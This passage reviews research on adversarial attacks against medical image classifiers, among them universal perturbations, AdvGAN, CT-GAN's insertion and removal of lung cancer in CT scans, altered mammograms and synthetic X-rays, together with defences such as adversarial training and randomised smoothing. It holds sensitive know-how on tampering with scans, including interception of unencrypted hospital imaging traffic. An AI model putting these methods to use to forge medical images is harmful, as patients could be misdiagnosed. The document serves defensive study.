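Hirano and colleagues built a universal perturbation from the same medical images that had trained the model. Hospitals keep such images private, but Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) showed in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* that an attacker does not need them.

They reasoned that a large network changes little when developers adapt it from ImageNet to a medical task. It should therefore respond to everyday photographs and medical images in much the same way, and a pattern that disrupts it on one should disrupt it on the other. They ran the same method on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, converted to grey for the models that read scans, and added the resulting patterns to medical images.

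Against Inception v3, these patterns had fooling rates of about 80% on skin photographs and 50% on chest X-rays, at the same relative size as before. On OCT scans the rate was about 60%, with a larger perturbation limit of about 20 grey levels. The patterns were less effective than those made from medical images but much more effective than random ones. Patterns made from photographs in Open Images, another public collection, worked about as well, except on OCT scans, where the rate was about 40%.

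The X-ray figure again understates the problem, because the model labelled most of the X-rays normal, including those of patients with pneumonia. Targeted patterns made from photographs usually succeeded more than 90% of the time, but against ResNet-50, a pattern meant to produce the answer "melanoma" did no better than a random one.

Minagi and colleagues tested whether ImageNet pretraining caused the vulnerability by training Inception v3 from random weights on the medical images alone. Patterns from everyday photographs worked less well against these models but still caused errors. Training this way barely reduced accuracy on OCT scans and X-rays, but on skin photographs accuracy fell from 87.7% to 79.2%. Starting from ImageNet weights therefore makes this attack easier, as it does for transfer between retinal models, but it isn't the only reason the attack works.

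The attacker in these experiments no longer needs patients' images but still needs the model's weights, which he might get from a published model or by breaking into a company's computers. Without them, he would have to compute the pattern on a substitute model, and it might not transfer to the target.

All these experiments used research models. Joel and colleagues mention Transpara and Mammoscreen, two breast-cancer products cleared for sale in the United States, but attacked classifiers they had trained themselves. A commercial product may have private training data, its own way of preparing images and an architecture that outsiders don't know. Bortsova and colleagues' results suggest that private training data and an unknown architecture would make transferred attacks less reliable, though neither would stop someone who had obtained the weights.

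## Generative networks as attackers and as defences, 2014 to 2026

An attacker can train a network to generate a tiny perturbation for each new image almost instantly. Otherwise, the attacker must either use a fairly large pattern that works for every patient or compute a tiny perturbation separately for each image. The same kind of network can also add a fake tumour to a scan, deceiving both the doctor and the software. Both attacks and a well-known defence developed from the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow introduced in 2014, the same year as FGSM.

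### The generator and the discriminator

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two networks against each other to make new images resembling those in a given collection. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image, G(z). The discriminator D takes an image x and returns the probability that it came from the real collection. The researchers compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, who force each other to improve until nobody can tell the fake money from the real.

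Their objective is

min over G, max over D: average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

The first average is over real images and the second over generated ones. The discriminator raises the total by giving real images a probability near 1 and generated images a probability near 0. The generator affects only the second average, and it lowers the total by producing images that the discriminator classifies as real. The two networks therefore play a zero-sum game, which *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes as minimisation in an outer loop and maximisation in an inner one.

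One round of training goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of random lists and turn them into images with the generator.
2. Draw an equally large batch of real images.
3. Adjust the discriminator's weights slightly to raise the total.
4. Draw new random lists and adjust the generator's weights slightly to lower the total.

In step 4, backpropagation runs through the discriminator to the pixels of each generated image, and then into the generator. The gradient at each pixel gives the direction to change it to make the image pass as real. An attacker computes the same kind of gradient to fool a classifier, but step 4 uses it to improve the generator's weights.

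With this objective, the generator hardly learns early in training, when its fakes are crude. If the discriminator gives a fake a 0.01 probability of being real, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's raw score (logit) is only 0.01 in size. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead, which has a slope of 0.99 at the same point.

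They also proved what happens in the ideal case. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives each image the probability

p_real / (p_real + p_generated)

where the two terms are how often the image occurs in the real data and in the generator's output. If the generator makes an image twice as often as it really occurs, the answer is 1/3. The generator does best when it matches the real data exactly, and the discriminator can then only answer 1/2 every time. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. In practice, a generator can collapse and turn many different random lists into the same image.

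GAN training and adversarial training are different methods, though they are easy to confuse because both solve a min-max problem. Adversarial training trains a classifier against a procedure such as PGD, which has no weights and starts again with every image. A GAN trains a generator against a second network, the discriminator, which learns during training to tell generated images from real ones. Adversarial training produces a classifier that resists perturbations. GAN users normally keep the generator and discard the discriminator, and ordinary GAN training makes neither network resistant to adversarial perturbations.

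### A generator that draws perturbations

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, turned the generator into an attacker. Their method, AdvGAN, gives the generator a real image x instead of random numbers, and the generator returns a perturbation G(x). The altered image x + G(x) then goes to both a discriminator and the classifier under attack. Training minimises

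L_target + α L_GAN + β L_size

L_target is low when the classifier gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. L_GAN is low when the discriminator fails to distinguish the altered image from a real one. L_size penalises a perturbation whose 2-norm exceeds a set limit. α and β are weights.

The attacker needs the classifier's gradients to train AdvGAN's generator, but not to use it afterwards. The trained generator made 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, while FGSM took 0.06 seconds and a Carlini-Wagner style search took more than three hours. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale, AdvGAN made the classifier give the attacker's chosen answer 98.3% of the time. The rate fell to 91.1% without the discriminator.

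Xiao and colleagues also attacked classifiers without using their weights. They trained a substitute model on the target's outputs, then trained the generator against the substitute. When the substitute was trained only on ordinary images, the attack succeeded on 10.3% of CIFAR-10 images against one target, a 32-layer ResNet. Alternating between improving the generator and querying the target with the generator's newest images raised the rate to 78.5%. Their claim that this attack does not depend on transfer seems too strong, because the examples still have to work on a network other than the one that supplied the gradients, although the repeated queries keep the two networks similar on the generator's images.

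Adversarial training held up much better. AdvGAN's success rate was between 14% and 29% against adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, and between 6% and 19% against those for MNIST. It beat FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack in 14 of 15 comparisons, but all of these attacks were designed against the undefended versions of the networks. The paper's abstract says AdvGAN won a public MNIST challenge with "92.76% accuracy". This is the defended model's accuracy under attack, not AdvGAN's success rate, so even the winning black-box attack fooled the model on only about 7% of digits.

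Fifty online workers saw pairs of original and altered ImageNet pictures for two seconds each and chose the altered picture as more realistic 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. The perturbations were small, at ε = 0.01, or between two and three grey levels out of 255 if the pixels ran from 0 to 1.

The time saved hardly matters to a fraudster altering a few files, but it would matter more to someone altering thousands of images as they pass through a network.

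### Defence by redrawing the image

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generator for protection. A generator trained on clean images should be able to draw something close to any clean image, but it has never learned to draw adversarial noise. Before classifying an image x, their system therefore looks for the random list z that makes

‖G(z) − x‖²

as small as possible, and gives the classifier G(z) in place of x. The search takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting points and keeps the best result. It must stop at a reasonable point, because with too many steps the generator begins to reproduce the adversarial noise as well.

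The table shows the accuracy of one of their classifiers under FGSM with ε = 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes. The black-box figures are for two substitute models.

| Test | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 99.7% | 93.4% |
| White-box FGSM, no defence | 21.7% | 10.2% |
| White-box FGSM, Defense-GAN | 98.8% | 87.9% |
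| Black-box FGSM, Defense-GAN | 91.4% and 93.1% | 47.9% and 58.6% |

Defense-GAN's apparently excellent white-box results should have been a warning, because an attacker with full knowledge of the system did much less damage than one who had only a substitute model. This is one of the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed the same year. Attacking the whole system requires carrying the gradient back through 200 search steps, and Samangouei and colleagues regarded that difficulty as part of the protection.

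Athalye and colleagues designed adaptive attacks against Defense-GAN. They first searched the generator's own images for ones that look like the original digit but get the wrong label, and found some. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would pass these images on unchanged, since the generator can draw them exactly, so its accuracy would be 0%. The real version searches imperfectly and often lands on a slightly different image, which spoils the attack. A second attack, which approximated the gradient of the search, reduced accuracy to 55%, and the remaining protection came from the imperfect search.

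That protection didn't last. A version of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) that appeared after this attack describes another attack, which averages over small random shifts of z to allow for the faulty search. Defense-GAN withstood only 3% of these attacks on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (2022) used the approximate gradient of Athalye and colleagues to reduce Defense-GAN's accuracy to 26.6%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists Defense-GAN among broken defences.

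None of these tests used medical images. Samangouei and colleagues warned that the defence is only as good as its GAN. This could be a serious problem for a hospital even without an attacker, because a generator trained on few examples of a rare lesion may be unable to reproduce it, and the nearest image it can produce might show healthy tissue.

### Adding and removing cancer in CT scans

A generator can also change what a medical image shows. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built software that adds lung cancer to a CT scan or removes it. They listed possible motives for such tampering, including insurance fraud, ransom, sabotage of research and forcing a politician to step down.

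CT-GAN alters only a small cube of tissue in the scan. It blanks out the cube's centre, and a generator fills the gap to match the surroundings. During training, a discriminator classifies the filled centre as real or fake, using both the centre and its surroundings. One generator was trained only on nodules (round growths in the lung) of 10 to 16 millimetres, so it always fills the gap with a large nodule. Another was trained only on harmless specks under 3 millimetres, so it fills the gap with nearly normal lung. All the training scans came from a free public collection of 888 scans, which contained only 169 nodules of the right size for the first generator.

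Matching the surrounding tissue turned out to be important. For comparison, Mirsky and colleagues used software to paste real nodules from other scans into healthy lungs. A radiologist who knew that some scans were fake identified all ten fakes, because the pasted nodules cut across airways and had the wrong grain. The radiologist also called three of ten authentic scans fake.

For the main test, three radiologists diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing that some had been altered. Thirty had cancer added, 30 had it removed and 20 were unaltered. Mirsky and colleagues gave the same scans to a screening program that had won a $1 million competition in 2017 for diagnosing lung cancer.

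| Reader | Cancer added: diagnosed with cancer | Cancer removed: diagnosed as healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 2 years' experience | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Radiologist, 5 years' experience | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Radiologist, 7 years' experience | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Screening program | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The paper's summary gives the radiologists' rates as 99% for added cancer and 94% for removed cancer, but the patient counts in the second column come to 90%. The summary also says the program was wrong about every altered patient, but the table shows it found cancer in four of the patients whose nodules CT-GAN was meant to remove. Neither discrepancy changes the conclusion. The radiologists weren't careless, since they made only one mistake in 60 readings of unaltered scans. They thought a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one radiologist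 reported anything odd, which was some noise where a nodule had been.

Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. The radiologists still misdiagnosed patients with added cancer 60% of the time and those with removed cancer 87% of the time. Each percentage is rough because it comes from only 15 readings of five patients. In 30 judgements of places where CT-GAN had removed a nodule, the radiologists recognised the tampering twice. They also raised five false alarms about places where nothing had been removed.

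The team also tested, with a hospital's permission, whether an outsider could access the scans. They connected a small device to the network between a CT scanner and the image archive, and used it to intercept a scan of a medical dummy in a form they could alter. The hospital did not encrypt this traffic. Its software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, said that encrypting it was not common practice. The test covered only one hospital, but the supplier's answer suggests that unencrypted traffic was not unusual in 2019.

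### Altered mammograms

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test with mammograms from 1,284 women at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. They trained one generator to turn a normal mammogram into one that appears to show cancer, and another to do the reverse. Unlike CT-GAN, each generator redraws the whole image, though it learns to keep most of the original the same. The images were 1,728 by 1,408 pixels, large for a GAN at the time.

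Their diagnostic classifier had an AUROC of 0.82 on real images. At a threshold of 0.5 it correctly classified 363 of the 438 real test images, and the altered versions changed its answer for 251 of these, or 69.1%. Removing cancer worked far better than adding it:

- of 44 cancers that the classifier had found, it missed 42 after the alteration
- of 319 normal images that it had classified correctly, it called 209 cancerous after the alteration.

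Zhou and colleagues also computed an AUROC for the altered images, counting the diagnosis that the generator was meant to imitate as the right one. It was 0.94, so the classifier separated fake cancers from fake normal images better than it separated real ones, perhaps because the generators exaggerate the signs of disease. The discriminator also had nearly the same design as the classifier, so some of the effect may have come from subtle patterns that transfer between such networks and that a radiologist wouldn't notice.

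Five breast radiologists then tried to recognise the fakes. They first looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and marked each as real, fake or uncertain. Next they studied 100 examples, each showing a real image beside its altered version and a map of the differences, without further explanation. Finally they judged 440 new images. The table shows the share of each kind they identified correctly.

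| Years of experience | Fakes, before training | Fakes, after | Real images, before | Real images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Looking at pairs of images as training did not improve the five radiologists' average accuracy on the mixed images, which was 64.2% before the training and 63.6% after it. Only one radiologist clearly improved overall. Another found more fakes but became so suspicious that she rejected or doubted half of the real images, and the least experienced found fewer fakes than before. The table gives little support for Zhou and colleagues' view that the training showed promise, especially for experienced readers, though a better course might work.

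In the test, the radiologists saw images with less detail than usual and had no earlier mammograms of the same woman for comparison, so they may do better in clinical practice. But they were also looking for fakes, and half of the images were fake. A radiologist who expects every image to be genuine will probably miss more fakes.

### Synthetic X-rays in 2026

The mammogram and CT experiments required training a GAN on medical images, but by 2026 anyone could ask a chatbot for an X-ray. In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (*Radiology*, March 2026), Tordjman and colleagues tested how convincing these X-rays are. Seventeen radiologists from 12 centres in six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic (Iversen, 2026, *Deepfake X-rays challenge radiologists and AI detection, study finds*).

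The images came in two sets. One mixed real X-rays of various parts of the body with images from ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The other consisted of chest X-rays, half of them from RoentGen, a free chest X-ray generator that Stanford researchers built. Both generators create a complete new image instead of altering a patient's own, and neither is a GAN.

Only seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) noticed on their own that some images were artificial when they didn't know what the study was about. Once they knew, they distinguished real from synthetic images with a mean accuracy of 75%. Comparing these percentages doesn't tell us how much the warning improved their skill, because the first is the share of radiologists who noticed and the second is the average share of images they judged correctly.

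The synthetic images were also medically convincing, as the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and synthetic images, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*. Years of experience made no difference to their ability to spot fakes, as in Zhou and colleagues' study, but radiologists who specialise in bones and joints did better than others. Tordjman said in RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) that the fakes often look "too perfect", with bones that are too smooth, for example, and spines that are too straight. A forger could presumably request less perfect images, and newer generators may not have this fault.

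Software did not reliably detect the fakes. Tordjman and colleagues asked four general-purpose vision-language models whether each X-ray in the ChatGPT set was real. GPT-4o, which had made the fakes, was right 85% of the time, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. All four models date from 2025 or earlier and none is a specialised detector, so these results are weak evidence of how well the best current methods can detect fakes.

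A wholly synthetic X-ray suits a different kind of fraud than an altered one. Tordjman mentioned lawsuits over fractures that never happened. Earlier X-rays of the supposed patient could expose the fake, as with a swapped photograph.

### When the doctor and the model agree

An invisible perturbation can make a classifier report cancer in a breast that looks healthy, or miss an obvious tumour. Zhou and colleagues argued that a radiologist can often catch such an attack because the software's result contradicts what the image shows. This safeguard works only if a radiologist reads the image and trusts their own judgement over the software's. It fails if an insurer uses a program to make decisions without human review, or if a hospital uses software to pick out normal scans that no doctor will read.

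If the attacker changes the anatomy shown in an image, the doctor and the software both report what the altered image shows, so they don't disagree in a way that would expose the attack. The attacker doesn't need the classifier's weights, and Mirsky and colleagues deceived the screening program without using its gradients. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because it would report a convincing fake cancer more reliably.

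Adversarial training does little against attacks that add a tumour to a scan or remove one, because such a change should alter the classifier's answer. The defender instead has to check whether the image is the one the scanner recorded, using digital signatures or software that looks for traces of tampering.

This kind of attack is harder to carry out in other respects, because the attacker must reach the file before anyone reads it and make a change that fits the patient's history and earlier scans. An added cancer leads to more tests, and a biopsy or new scan may show that nothing is there, but the patient may already have had weeks of fear or an unnecessary procedure. A removed cancer leads to no further tests, so the mistake may go unnoticed until the patient has symptoms or another scan. Removal was also the change that the radiologists in Mirsky and colleagues' study almost never recognised,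 even after a warning.

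## Hardening medical models, 2020 to 2026

Adversarial training has the best record of any defence against small calculated perturbations, though it doesn't help against fake tumours. Since 2020 researchers have tried it on many kinds of medical image. Its drawback is that hardened models usually make more mistakes on unaltered images.

Filtering each image before classification may require fewer resources than adversarial training, but it is riskier in medicine than elsewhere. Dong and colleagues point out that the part of a medical image that decides the diagnosis often covers only a few pixels. Unlike adversarial training, filtering alters the image, so a filter that removes a perturbation may also remove signs of disease.

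### Cancer on CT, mammograms and MRI

In *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021) tried adversarial training on the same kinds of scan that Joel and others used two years later to compare detectors. They trained separate VGG16 networks to recognise cancer in 2,600 lung nodules on CT, 1,696 breast lesions on mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions on MRI.

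The hardened versions were trained on batches that were half clean images and half images altered by seven-step PGD. The training budget was between 0.002 and 0.004, depending on the type of scan. Pixel values apparently ran from 0 to 1, a scale where one grey level out of 255 is about 0.004. The table shows accuracy under ten-step PGD.

| Training and attack | CT | Mammograms | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
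| Ordinary, no attack | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% |
| Ordinary, ε = 0.002 | 26.9% | 27.7% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.002 | 67.7% | 63.4% | 87.2% |
| Ordinary, ε = 0.004 | 25.6% | 23.9% | 6.4% |
| Ordinary, ε = 0.006 | 25.6% | 23.6% | 6.4% |

The improvement is large, but it applies to a perturbation of about half a grey level. The preprint's abstract makes this easy to miss. It first gives the accuracy of the ordinary models at ε = 0.004 and then the benefit of adversarial training, without mentioning that the second set of figures is for ε = 0.002. For larger budgets, Joel and colleagues plot the hardened models' accuracy without listing it, and report that the protection weakens as the perturbation grows. (They also give gains of 42.9 points for CT and 73.2 for MRI, which don't match their own accuracy figures. The differences are 40.8 and 62.9.)

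These results show no sign of gradient masking, since FGSM, the weaker attack, did slightly less damage to the hardened models than PGD. But PGD with ten steps is a fairly mild test, and the preprint doesn't report the hardened models' accuracy on clean images, so it doesn't show how much the hardening lowered it.

The training budget was hard to choose, because too small a budget added little robustness and too large a one kept the models from learning, so that they did badly on both clean and altered images. Joel and colleagues called their results "far from satisfactory" and noted that earlier attempts had produced mixed results. Hirano and others, for example, had found that adversarial training generally didn't help their classifiers against universal perturbations.

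The same experiment also tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday photographs. At ε = 0.004, PGD lowered its accuracy only from 86.1% to 71.9%. This supports the claim that medical classifiers are easier to attack, because the architecture and the attack were the same. The photographs even had ten categories, which gives an attacker more wrong answers to aim for. However, they were only 32 by 32 pixels, compared with 224 by 224 for the CT and MRI images.

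Joel and colleagues used perturbations to find images that a model is more likely to get wrong. They measured the smallest change that flipped the ordinary model's answer on each test image, and set aside the 20% of images that flipped most easily. Accuracy on the rest was 5.9 points higher for CT, 3.7 for mammograms and 5.2 for MRI. A hospital could send the easily flipped images to a radiologist. Sending the images on which the model is least confident might work just as well and takes much less computation, but Joel and colleagues didn't compare the two methods.

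### The price on clean images

Rodriguez and colleagues found that small networks resist attack better than large ones. They also measured how adversarial training affected accuracy on unperturbed images. The table shows results for their smallest and largest ResNets. The perturbation budgets are presumably in grey levels.

| Task and network | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | PGD, adversarial training |
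|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, ResNet-8 | 97.4% | 94.0% | 82.1% at ε = 10 |
| Chest X-ray, ResNet-50 | 96.9% | 89.9% | 61.1% at ε = 10 |
| Skin, ResNet-8 | 95.5% | 88.1% | 82.4% at ε = 1 |
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 95.2% | 89.6% | 74.9% at ε = 1 |
| OCT, ResNet-8 | 95.5% | 78.1% | 47.3% at ε = 4 |
| OCT, ResNet-50 | 95.2% | 88.7% | 68.0% at ε = 4 |

The small X-ray network is the most encouraging case. It lost 3.4 points on clean images and still classified 82% correctly after changes of ten grey levels, ten times the budget at which the ordinary ResNet-50 failed almost completely. At the other extreme, a 32-layer network lost 32 points on clean OCT scans. (The clean figures for ordinary training are identical for skin and OCT in all four ResNets, so one set may be a copying error.)

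*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) still describes lower accuracy on clean images as the usual result of adversarial training. Ilyas and others proposed that models rely on fragile features, which would explain the loss, since a hardened model can't use them.

### Separate normalisation for clean and altered images

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) argued in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* that much of this loss is avoidable. (This Han is not the one who led the electrocardiogram study.) They blamed batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to keep them in a convenient range.

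During training, the network processes images in batches. For each feature a that a layer computes, batch normalisation takes the mean m and the spread s over the batch and outputs

γ (a − m) / s + β

where γ and β are learned numbers. Once training is over, stored averages take the place of m and s.

Mixing clean and adversarial images in a batch can distort batch normalisation. Suppose a feature averages 1 on clean images and 3 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. In a half-and-half batch, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.1. A clean image with a value of 1.5, which is high for a clean image, is then normalised to about −0.45, as if it were low. It would be normalised to +1 if the batch contained only clean images.

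Han and colleagues therefore gave the network two sets of normalisation values, one for clean images and one for adversarial images, and shared all the other weights between them. Training minimises the average of

L(θ, γ; x, y) + max L(θ, γ′; x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where θ stands for the shared weights, and γ and γ′ for the two sets of normalisation values. They used PGD with ten steps and ε = 0.005 on a 0 to 1 scale, a little over one grey level.

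Researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on 191,027 chest X-rays and on much smaller collections of knee MRI and lung CT images. With a single set of normalisation values, adversarial training clearly lowered the AUROC on the two small collections and lowered it less on the X-rays. With two sets of values, they found no significant difference in AUROC between adversarial and ordinary training on any of the three collections.

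The finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that the models performed equally well, because the main X-ray test used only 202 images and the researchers counted a difference as significant only if chance would produce it less than one time in a thousand. Hardened models were less accurate and less stable on pneumonia, which appeared in only 2.4% of the X-rays. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the model with two sets nearly matched the ordinary one overall but did slightly worse on an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse.

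A bigger difficulty is that a hospital has to choose which set to use for each new image without knowing which images are adversarial. Han and colleagues describe no way of choosing, though their measurements suggest that the choice matters a great deal. The loss around an image changed dramatically when they switched sets. With the adversarial set, many layers performed nearly the same computation, much as in a model with ordinary adversarial training, while the clean set kept them distinct. In effect, the method produces an accurate classifier and a robust one that share most of their weights. A detector could choose between them, but an attacker would then try to fool the detector too.

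### Saliency maps that radiologists can read

Han and colleagues' second reason for recommending adversarial training concerned saliency maps. These maps mark the pixels that affect the loss most, and are meant to show a doctor which part of the image influenced the model. Six radiologists rated the maps for 100 images of each type, from 0 (no relation to the disease) to 5 (points clearly to it). The table shows their average ratings.

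| Model | X-ray | MRI | CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Adversarial training, one set of normalisation values | 2.20 | 0.74 | 2.32 |
| Adversarial training, two sets | 2.69 | 2.17 | 2.50 |

The maps of hardened models often showed the outline of the heart or the edge of a tumour, while those of ordinary models looked almost like noise.

A short calculation shows why. For a small ε, the worst-case loss is approximately

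L(x, y) + ε ‖∇ₓL‖₁

where the last factor is the sum of the sizes of the gradient's entries over all pixels. Adversarial training lowers this total, so it charges the network for every pixel to which it is sensitive. The cheapest solution is to be sensitive only to pixels that help a lot with the answer. The same charge discourages the use of faint but helpful patterns, which is how the method can make a model easier to interpret and less accurate at once.

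Adding random noise to the training images didn't have the same effect as adversarial training. One radiologist rated maps from two noise-trained X-ray models at 1.14 and 1.35, and maps from an adversarially trained model at 2.14.

These ratings are better than those of ordinary models, but not high. On the researchers' scale, 2 means a doubtful connection with the disease and 3 means a definite but partial one. Han and colleagues also left open whether such maps improve doctors' diagnoses. Doctors might even trust a usually accurate map too much when it is wrong.

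### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Another approach is to change the architecture. Convolutional networks slide small filters over an image and combine neighbouring pixels into larger patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and computes how much each patch should influence the others.

In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) compared a ResNet with a vision transformer on microscope slides of tumours. The main task was to distinguish three types of kidney cancer. They trained both models on slides from 897 patients and tested them on slides from 249 patients from a different source. They attacked the models using PGD with budgets of 0.00025, 0.00075 and 0.0015. The table shows the AUROC.

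| Model | No attack | Low ε | Medium ε | High ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Vision transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Vision transformer, adversarially trained | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

Without adversarial training, the transformer was much more robust than the ResNet. On a second task, telling two types of stomach cancer apart, PGD at the high budget reduced the ordinary ResNet's AUROC from 0.782 to zero.

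Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded that pathology software should use transformers instead of convolutional networks. That is reasonable advice for developers who won't use adversarial training. With adversarial training, the kidney results favour the ResNet, which had the highest AUROC under all three attacks and lost only 0.006 on clean images. The stomach results favour the transformer. At the high budget, the hardened transformer had an AUROC of 0.657 and the hardened ResNet 0.595, though neither model would be much use in a clinic at that level.

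They also tried Han and colleagues' two sets of normalisation values on the ResNet. The method protected it well but no better than plain adversarial training.

The researchers attributed the transformer's robustness to its gradients and deep features. Its gradients were smaller than the ResNet's, so a step of a given size changed its loss less. Its deep features kept the cancer types further apart, and attacks disturbed those features less. The researchers suspected that working with whole patches makes a transformer less dependent on fine lines and edges, where small perturbations have most of their effect.

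Small gradients can also be a sign of gradient masking. But the transformer also resisted Square Attack, which changes random squares of the image and uses no gradients. At the high budget, this attack succeeded on 24.0% of 450 image tiles with the ordinary ResNet and 3.1% with the ordinary transformer. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because a larger convolutional network with more pre-training was about as vulnerable as the ResNet.

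The perturbation budgets limit what anyone can conclude from this study. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the "high" budget was less than 0.4 of a grey level, so saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round the change away. At the next reported budget, 0.1, every model failed, and AutoAttack, the standard collection of attacks, succeeded on 48% to 62% of tiles regardless of architecture or training. Most budgets in other medical studies lie between these two values. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues put the threshold for noticing the change above 0.1, but they based this on one doctor looking at three tiles.

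Adversarial training also failed to protect against AdvDrop, an attack that removes fine detail from an image instead of adding a perturbation. At its strongest setting, AdvDrop fooled the ordinary ResNet on 56% of tiles and the hardened one on 76%. For the transformer, the rate rose from 45% to 64% after hardening. Training on PGD may have made both networks depend more on the detail that AdvDrop removes, though the study doesn't test this.

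### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies show similar gains and losses when larger perturbations are allowed. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, a 2026 paper, tested adversarially trained models on five public collections at ε = 4/255, or four grey levels. It reports balanced accuracy, which gives every category equal weight regardless of how many images it has.

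| Images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 76.1% | 57.5% |
| Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| OCT scans | 72.6% | 59.0% |
| Organs on CT | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.8% | 64.8% |

Models that relied on fragile features had 0% accuracy under the same attack, while the hardened models kept most of their accuracy. However, the hardened models' error rates on clean images, between 16% and 27%, would be a problem even without an attacker.

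*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a combination of two versions of PGD that need no manual tuning, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack. AutoAttack isn't an adaptive attack, but this matters less for plain adversarial training than for other defences. Plain adversarial training has no filter or detector to get around, and a thorough white-box attack is already close to the best an attacker can do.

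Other results are weaker evidence of how a model would perform against a determined attacker. *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training restored a skin-disease transformer's accuracy on altered images to 90.0%, and concludes that such models can be safe for real medical use if properly protected. Accuracy under a particular attack is not enough to support that conclusion.

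In August 2026, *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* described a defence against adversarial X-rays generated by a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step. The defence adds these X-rays to the training data with their correct labels and retrains the classifier. If the defender generates the X-rays only once, before retraining, an attacker can generate new ones against the retrained classifier, a weakness that PGD training avoids.

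Researchers have also begun to harden models that answer in text. *SafeMed-R1* (2025), for example, reports that an adversarially trained vision-language model was 91.5% accurate on clean images and 84.5% accurate under PGD attack.

### A guarantee from random noise

None of these tests can rule out a better attack. Randomised smoothing can, within a limited distance of the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard version of the guarantee in 2019. It works with any classifier:

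1. Make many copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
2. Classify every copy.
3. Return the most common answer.
4. From the share of copies that received this answer, compute how far an attacker can move the image without changing the result.

The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ for each pixel. If the classifier gives the winning answer with a probability of at least p under this noise, the guaranteed radius is

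R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. No perturbation with a 2-norm below R can change the smoothed answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds of noisy images, one around the original and one around the altered image. If the attacker moves the image only slightly, the clouds overlap so much that the classifier must give similar answers on both. In the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's move separates the two answers. The probability of the winning answer then falls from p to

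Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ)

and reaches one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ = R.

Suppose σ = 0.25 on a 0 to 1 scale, which is heavy noise of about 64 grey levels, and p = 0.99. Then R = 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. Changing every pixel of a 224 by 224 X-ray by ε gives a 2-norm of 224ε, so the guarantee covers a change of only 0.0026 per pixel, or two thirds of a grey level. More agreement between the copies hardly helps. If all of 10,000 copies receive the same answer, one can claim with 99.9% confidence only that p exceeds 0.9993. The radius is then 0.80, which is still less than one grey level per pixel.

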